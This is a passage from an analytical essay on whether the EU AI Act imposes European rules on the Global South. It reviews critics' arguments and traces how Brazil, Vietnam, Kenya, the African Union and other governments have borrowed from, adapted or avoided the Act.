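In *Taking Empires Seriously*, a review of Bradford's later book *Digital Empires*, law professors Reichman and Purnhagen (2025) draw the most direct link between data colonialism and the AI Act. They cite Couldry and Mejias and describe EU digital law, including the AI Act, as a shield against the American model of data extraction. They also observe that critics could call exporting this law a new form of colonialism, one that imposes legal frameworks and obliges others to share data with Europe to prove compliance. In their view, an empire that dominates others without sharing power with them is colonial by definition.

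This extension is their own. It leaves out the appropriation of human life for profit, which makes data colonialism colonial for Couldry and Mejias. The technical documents that a company gives a regulator are hardly comparable. Without that appropriation, the argument is close to the charge of regulatory imperialism under a different name.

Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, accuse the large regulatory powers of cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice. Cultural imposition means forcing one society's norms and customs on another, as colonial governments did. Hermeneutical injustice, a term from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, means that people can't make an important part of their experience understood because their society lacks the concepts for it. The concepts are missing because these people's group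 had too little part in forming them. A standard example is a woman who was sexually harassed before the phrase "sexual harassment" existed. Gwagwa and Mollema argue that laws such as the AI Act use Northern standards to decide which technologies deserve protection or prohibition, and that these standards are mistaken for universal ones.

Most of their examples concern AI products, such as chatbots that learned mainly from the Western internet and miss the nuances of a local language. They give no case in which the Act itself has obscured anyone's experience. A better example would be the workers in Kenya whom Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025) mention in *TWAILing AI Governance*. Contractors pay them very little to review graphic material to train AI systems, and the work leaves them with severe psychological trauma. The AI Act's risk categories deal with what a finished system does to people, and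 Article 1 of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) provides for protection from the harmful effects "of AI systems in the Union". If Kenya copied those categories, its AI law would have no category for one of the AI harms Kenyans know best, though its labour law might still cover the workers.

Gwagwa and Mollema go too far when they write that countries in the Global South must comply with European laws or give up trade, and so cannot determine their own rules. The AI Act binds a Kenyan exporter but does not require Kenya to legislate. Casilli warned about claims like theirs, which imply that Kenya's parliament has nothing to decide. Gwagwa and Mollema are more careful on other points. They do not object to Western values as such, they accept that EU laws may do good, and unlike Couldry and Mejias, they call the comparison with colonialism a metaphor.

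Gwagwa and Mollema look to the United Nations for a remedy. They argue that states should first agree on the main benefits and harms of AI, including those that people in poorer countries experience, and then on common standards and ways to coordinate. They hoped that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, would include both principles, although they doubted that an institution produced by an unequal world was ideal for the purpose.

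Effoduh and Mudeyi work within Third World Approaches to International Law, a school of legal scholarship which holds that international law preserves old hierarchies while appearing neutral. They compare the AI Act and the OECD's AI principles to the legal codes that colonial powers transplanted, because African states must adapt to rules they had little part in making. Their complaint about participation is fair, but they do not show that anyone forced an African state to adopt the Act.

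Effoduh and Mudeyi identify a more definite constraint in investment treaties, which often protect foreign companies against new rules that would cut their profits. A government that tightens its data law may therefore face a claim from the companies it wants to restrain. Effoduh and Mudeyi want international law to recognise data sovereignty, much as newly independent states claimed control of their oil and minerals. They treat the GDPR as a precedent and ask the Global South to go further and demand the economic benefits of its data. Couldry and Mejias disagree with this approach to the extent that their objection to paying individuals for data would seem to apply to governments as well, since a state that profits from its citizens' data has a reason to keep collecting it.

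### A product-safety law as a model for rights

In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) argue from the EU's own values rather than from a decolonial position. They think the AI Act could weaken those values abroad by succeeding as a model.

The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power to do so, and protecting fundamental rights is not a sufficient basis by itself. It therefore based the Act mainly on its power to regulate the internal market and modelled it on product-safety law, where risk is the likelihood of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. This formula works less well for rights than for a battery that may catch fire, because some harms to rights are hard to measure and others build up from small wrongs. Suppose that scoring systems deduct a few points from people from one district whenever they apply for a job, a loan or a flat. Each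 deduction is small, but together they could shut those people out of much of ordinary life.

Providers must translate the Act's abstract duties into software, and they usually assess their own compliance. Much of the detailed guidance comes from private standards bodies, whose technical discussions are rarely open to the public.

Almada and Radu expect these weaknesses to spread abroad in two ways. Buyers abroad may assume that a product meeting the European standard respects their rights, so nobody looks for harms the standard omits. Legislatures may also copy the Act because they lack technical staff, even though most of them, unlike the EU, could legislate on rights directly. Inside Europe, the GDPR and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights fill some of the gaps, but a country that copies only the AI Act gets product-safety rules without these other protections.

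The final Act is somewhat better than this suggests, since it gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems. Almada and Radu also wrote before any law modelled on the Act could show its effects, so they were making a prediction. But they point to one case in which the EU narrowed the alternatives. When the Council of Europe was negotiating a convention on AI that started from human rights, the EU's draft instructions to its negotiators were to seek a text fully compatible with the AI Act.

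ITIF's Center for Data Innovation calls the same law too strict for poorer countries. Both criticisms could be right, because a law can require a lot of paperwork and still protect rights badly.

### Selling abroad what Europe bans

The Act bans social scoring in the EU but does not stop a company in Munich from building a social-scoring system and selling it to a government in Asia or Africa.

This follows from the definitions. The Act prohibits placing a banned system on the market, putting it into service or using it. The definitions that accompany the European Union's *Article 2 Scope* (2024) define the first as making a system available "on the Union market" and tie the second to first use "in the Union". A sale to a foreign ministry for use in its own country is neither. The prohibition would probably apply if the company ran the system from Munich on the ministry's behalf, because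 Article 2 also covers deployers located in the EU. It would probably also apply if somebody used the results in Europe.

Legislators knew that the AI Act would not stop the export of systems banned within the EU. Amnesty International's *EU AI Act at risk as European Parliament may legitimize abusive technologies* called on them to prohibit such exports. When negotiators reached a provisional deal in December 2023 without this ban, Amnesty called the result "a dangerous double standard".

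It is less certain how much harm the gap does. Burns (2024), in *The Real "Brussels Effect" and Responsible Global Use of AI*, warns that it could damage democracy in the Global South. He notes that the EU exported digital services worth $770 billion in 2022, but that figure isn't broken down by industry, so we can learn little from it about surveillance. He also cites a preprint that ranks Germany and France among the leading countries in AI surveillance technology, but he documents no sale of a system that the Act bans.

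The evidence is better for surveillance equipment in general. A statement on the website of EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, refers to human rights violations in China and the Occupied Palestinian Territories that European surveillance technology made easier. Amnesty International found cameras from the Dutch company TKH Security attached to police infrastructure. However, a camera is not a banned AI system. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which Burns does not mention, also allows it to require licences for some surveillance exports, but the regulation does not follow the AI Act's list of bans.

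In one respect, this complaint fits the colonial comparison better than any other about the Act, because Europe would be protecting its own residents from a technology while its companies profited from selling it elsewhere. But critics of regulatory imperialism object to European law reaching beyond Europe's borders, and the problem here is that it stops there.

### Where the two critiques conflict

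| | Regulatory imperialism | Data colonialism |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | European rules govern people who had no say in them and may suffer from them | Companies appropriate human life as data for profit |
| Wrongdoer | The EU | The social quantification sector, American and Chinese alike |
| Victim | Companies, consumers and legislatures outside Europe | Anyone whose life yields data, most of all where colonial inequalities persist |
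| Remedy | Less European-style regulation, or recognition of other countries' laws | Resistance to continuous collection, with laws that challenge it at the root |

Gwagwa and Mollema fall between the two columns, as do Effoduh and Mudeyi. Both pairs share the complaint that outsiders had no say, but they want stronger rules that more countries have helped to write, whereas ITIF wants lighter ones.

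The disagreement is sharpest over data that crosses borders. Effoduh and Mudeyi praise laws that keep data inside a country, because local people may then benefit from the data. ITIF blames such restrictions for economic losses in South Africa and Indonesia. Couldry and Mejias would not be satisfied with either position, since a company or a ministry can monitor people just as closely when their data is stored in Johannesburg.

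Amnesty International wants the EU to ban its companies from exporting AI systems that are prohibited in the EU. This ban would divide the critics as well. It would bind only sellers in Europe, but it would let Brussels decide which technologies a government elsewhere could buy from them. Critics who object to European rules because people outside the EU had no vote on them would have to object to this one too, unless the people the foreign government meant to score or watch had no real vote either.

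## What governments in the Global South have done

Countries may adopt laws worded like the EU AI Act for several reasons, so identifying the reason requires examining how each law came about. If the EU had forced a country to copy the Act, one would expect to find a clause in a trade agreement, a condition attached to aid, or a law that followed European pressure and that hardly anyone at home had wanted. Legislators may also imitate the Act because it carries prestige, or because they lack the staff to write their own law. They may learn from it, if they can see how it has worked. Or people at home may want AI regulated for their own reasons and draw on the European text to do it.

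### Brazil's AI bill

A good deal of Brazil's AI bill is Brazilian in origin, although Mei and Broyde wondered how much. The Senate assigned the drafting to a committee of jurists, who worked for about a year, held public hearings and took written proposals from the public. They combined the EU Act's risk-based approach with a Brazilian tradition of regulating through individual and collective rights, according to *Technology & Human Rights*, a publication of New York University's human rights centre. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the result in 2023 as Bill 2338.

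Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, describe the version of the bill that went to the Senate floor. They write for Data Privacy Brasil, a research and advocacy group that contributed to the draft and wanted it passed, so they are well informed but not neutral. Like the EU AI Act, the bill bans some uses of AI, including social scoring by public authorities, and places heavier duties on high-risk uses. Both high-risk lists cover hiring, school admissions, access to essential services and border control.

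Other parts of Brazil's bill go further than the Act. Everyone affected by an AI system, whatever its level of risk, would have the right to know that they are dealing with one and to be protected from unlawful discrimination. People affected by high-risk systems could demand an explanation, contest the decision and have a human review it. Of these, the Act gives Europeans only the explanation, and they have to rely on the GDPR for human review. The bill would also ban autonomous weapons, whereas the Act does not cover military AI. Companies that train AI on protected works would have to pay the owners, which the Act does not require. Almada and Radu feared that countries copying the Act would get product-safety rules without the rights that surround them in Europe, but Brazil's senators voted for both.

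Zanatta and Rielli also contrast the EU's central AI Office with the Brazilian plan, in which the data protection authority would coordinate the existing regulators for telecommunications, health, aviation and banking. They overstate the difference, because national authorities in Europe enforce most of the high-risk rules. Brazil chose its plan for domestic reasons. Businesses did not want a powerful new agency, and senators dropped the idea in 2024.

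Even the shared vocabulary is weaker evidence of European influence than it looks. Brazil's bill defines an AI system much as the Act does, as a machine-based system that has some degree of autonomy, pursues explicit or implicit objectives and generates predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. But *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) points out that the Act's definition came from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Brazil endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, so its drafters could have taken the wording from either source.

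The fight over the bill was also largely Brazilian. In 2021 and 2022, much of the private sector wanted a law of general principles without risk tiers, but did not get one. The National Confederation of Industry had more success in November 2024, when Eduardo Gomes, the senator in charge of the text, removed rules on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact assessments. Artists including Caetano Veloso and Fernanda Torres campaigned for the copyright rules, which Gomes kept despite an attempt to delete them. More than 35,000 people registered their support for the bill on the Congress website. Zanatta and Rielli name banks, unions, industry federations and musicians among the participants, but no European institution.

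Data Privacy Brasil's position is awkward for both sides of the debate about imperialism. In a 2024 study, the group sought to distinguish the Brazilian discussion from "legal transplantation and even colonization", yet it campaigned for strict rules and protested when senators weakened them. Brazilians can evidently object to copying Europe and still want much of what European law contains. Europe's example probably still helped them. *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, an account of the Brazilian debate, predicted that the Act's approval would add momentum in Brazil, but that conflicting interests there would make the process long.

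Brazil's Senate passed its AI bill unanimously on 10 December 2024, but on 1 October 2026 the bill was still in the Chamber of Deputies, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had agreed to a vote on 27 May 2026. Political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the electoral calendar prevented it, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). In June, Motta said that the text was still being prepared and had to be discussed with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*,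 2026).

Brazilian campaigners have had trouble following the deputies' changes to the bill. In December 2025 a coalition of digital rights groups asked the deputy in charge to release the new draft and allow time to study it, according to Transparência Brasil's *Urgency of transparency and greater participation of civil society* (2025). Their complaint about having no voice was directed at Brazil's legislature rather than the EU.

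Meanwhile, Brazilian regulators have gone ahead without the law. Federal Council of Medicine rules that took effect in August 2026 forbid AI systems from giving patients a diagnosis directly. The telecommunications regulator has set eight principles for AI, and the data protection authority is supervising tests of three companies' products. Brazil does not appear to be working to a European deadline, although a government under pressure can also stall.

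### Other laws with risk tiers

Peru passed Law 31814 in July 2023, about a year before the EU adopted the Act but two years after the Commission proposed it. The law is short and mainly promotes AI for economic and social development, with risk-based standards as one of its principles. An implementing regulation added lists of prohibited and high-risk uses in September 2025, when the final European text was already available. Bradford's de jure effect cannot explain either text, because the EU's high-risk duties have not yet taken effect.

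Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect in March 2026. Like the EU AI Act, it sorts systems by risk, but it uses three levels and adds state support for a domestic AI industry. Vietnam is a one-party state, so a government can evidently borrow the EU's risk tiers without sharing the EU's views on fundamental rights.

In Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia have borrowed most clearly from the EU AI Act. Both countries' draft laws ban "unacceptable" risks and impose requirements on lesser ones. Kenya's bill would also create an AI Commissioner and an advisory committee. The legal scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), call such borrowing part of the "Europeanisation of African law". They object that the EU's approach was designed for mature markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights, though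 they do not think it is bad in itself and want African countries to legislate on AI. They also fear that an AI law would go unenforced, like many of Africa's data protection laws.

Yilma and Mutung'u attribute the borrowing to habit and to a "compulsion to signal regulatory modernity", meaning imitation for the sake of prestige. Such imitation can produce a bad law, but African legislators are mostly the ones who can fix this. They could start from questions such as who benefits when a government uses AI in policing, or who is harmed when a moderation system fails in an African language.

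Models other than Europe's are also in use. Nigeria's House of Representatives gave four combined AI bills a second reading in December 2024. One of them, on the control of AI use, requires risk assessment but has no risk levels like the EU's, according to Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*. An earlier Kenyan bill, from 2023, would have set up a professional society to license work in robotics and AI. The bills Okolo and Raji describe vary too much to support their claim that the Brussels effect "compels" poorer countries to conform to European frameworks.

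### Governments that chose lighter rules

India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures instead of a general AI statute. South Africa's government began with a national policy framework in 2024 rather than a bill. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide to AI governance in February 2024, addressed largely to businesses.

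The Asian cases matter most for the charge of coercion because European lobbying is on record there. Reuters reported in July 2023 that the EU and its member states had sent officials for talks with at least ten Asian countries, including India, Singapore and the Philippines, hoping they would adopt similar rules. The response was lukewarm. Several of these governments preferred to wait, and ASEAN went on to publish its voluntary guide. The lobbying was a form of pressure, but governments lobby each other constantly, and this attempt largely failed. The Act gives the EU no means of punishing a state for declining. ASEAN's lighter approach did not bind its members either, since Vietnam passed its law almost two years after the guide came out.

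### Official complaints about European rules

Most of the critics who call the AI Act imperialist or colonial are scholars and think tanks. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025), for example, is an academic paper that warns of "regulatory imperialism", not a statement of Guatemalan policy. It predicts that Guatemalan companies will comply with the Act to keep their European customers and then lobby their government for the same rules at home. This would be a clear example of the Brussels effect, but Guatemala has too few AI exporters for it to happen.

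Governments have used this language about another European law, the EU's 2023 deforestation regulation. It requires companies that sell palm oil, coffee, cocoa and several other goods in Europe to show that the goods do not come from recently cleared land. Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, called the regulation "regulatory imperialism". In September 2023, 17 countries, including Indonesia, Brazil, Peru, Nigeria and Guatemala, sent a joint letter of protest to the heads of the EU institutions, saying that the regulation took too little account of local conditions and would hurt small farmers.

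The AI Act does not seem to have provoked a joint protest of this sort. Brazil signed the letter on deforestation while it was working on an AI law with European elements, so fear of complaining cannot be the reason. A more likely reason is that the deforestation regulation threatens exports on which millions of farmers depend and requires sellers to trace goods to individual plots of land. Few of these countries sell much high-risk AI to Europe, and those that do have no high-risk duties to meet yet. Their governments' attitude could change after December 2027, particularly in countries with a large software industry, such as India.

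### Rules that countries write together

African governments have also tried to set priorities jointly. The African Union, which has 55 members, adopted a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. It is not binding. Okolo and Raji find some of the Act's language in it, but a different way of classifying risk. The Act ranks uses of AI by how dangerous they are. The strategy groups harms by their source or target:

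- environmental risks, such as electronic waste and the water that data centres consume
- system-level risks, such as bias and failures of data protection
- structural risks, including unemployment and unequal access to AI
- risks to African values, including the loss of indigenous knowledge

Okolo and Raji connect the environmental category to pollution from mining and oil in Africa, much of it caused by foreign companies. The categories also include issues that the Act's risk tiers largely omit, such as job losses. But the strategy is much easier to write than a law, because it does not have to assign duties or set consequences for failing to meet them.

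The EU is one of several outside influences on African policy. *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa* (Okolo, Abiero and Musoni, November 2026) places the Brussels effect and the reach of the AI Act alongside US-China competition and a series of international AI safety summits. An African government that refuses European rules may still depend on American cloud services or Chinese equipment.

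The United Nations has offered a wider forum since its members agreed the Global Digital Compact, in which Gwagwa and Mollema had placed their hopes. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was meant to give countries with little AI capacity more influence on the debate. In *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, Spiniello (2026) uses the Dialogue to criticise Bradford's picture of a world divided between American, Chinese and European digital empires. She argues that this picture explains why decisions in Brussels have effects elsewhere, but reduces everyone else to recipients of European rules, American platforms or Chinese infrastructure.

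Spiniello sees the African Union's strategy as a way for African states to agree on positions before negotiations reach their final stages, though she does not claim that it makes the Union a fourth empire. She worries that participation can be formally broad while a few powers still control the infrastructure, the agenda and the concepts. The Dialogue only partly answers the complaint that outsiders have no say, because it gives Kenya a seat in Geneva but no vote on the AI Act. Kihaki's *African leaders push for greater say in global AI rules* reported that African leaders were still pressing for more influence at the UN in September.

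### Why the Act has not spread like the GDPR

Almada expects the Act to be influential, but less so than the GDPR, for two reasons. First, many countries lack the technical and legal expertise to apply rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models, even if they would like to. Second, the Act may be less strict than laws elsewhere that protect rights directly. In that case, complying with the Act would not satisfy those laws, and companies would have less reason to treat it as a worldwide standard. Brazil's bill, if it passes, would be an example of such a law.

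The EU's model can also meet active resistance. Companies that might have lobbied for European rules at home may lobby against them if compliance costs too much or they can easily sell a separate version in Europe. Legislators who care about digital sovereignty may deliberately avoid the EU's model. Brazil faced both kinds of pressure, from industry federations and from campaigners wary of legal transplants, but kept the risk tiers. Lucas Costa dos Anjos, a researcher at Brazil's data protection authority, takes a similar middle position in *The “Brussels Effect” and beyond*, warning against transplanting the Act into countries that mostly import their AI but rejecting the idea that regulation and innovation are opposites.

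Almada also mentions gentler forms of influence, such as training foreign regulators and supporting institutions abroad. Officials who learned the subject from European colleagues will tend to think in European categories, even if no one has threatened them. Learning is hardest to distinguish from imposition in these cases, especially if the country can't afford to train its officials any other way.

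In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) treats the Act as one experiment among several. He draws on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's idea of experimentalist governance, in which independent jurisdictions face a common problem, none of them knows the best solution, and no central body sets the rules. Each tries something, watches the others and copies what seems to work in its own conditions. Their laws may converge over time, or stay different where circumstances differ. Crum thinks this approach suits AI because AI's risks are so uncertain and the Act is largely procedural and leaves much open. He treats experimentalism and the Brussels effect as points on a spectrum, so evidence for one does not exclude the other.

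Brazil's and Vietnam's selective borrowing fits Crum's account well. Kenya and Ethiopia fit it less well if Yilma and Mutung'u are right that the drafters there paid little attention to local conditions. It is also hard to call any of this learning, because regulators can learn from an experiment only after it has produced results. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk duties, so they have produced none. Countries that borrowed those duties may have had good reasons to like the design, but they could not know whether it worked.

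Crum also expects the EU to learn from other countries as much as they learn from it. Brazil's plan to make AI companies pay for the works they train on would be an obvious example for Europeans to study. The plan must still pass the Chamber of Deputies, where The Rio Times expects strong pressure to amend it.
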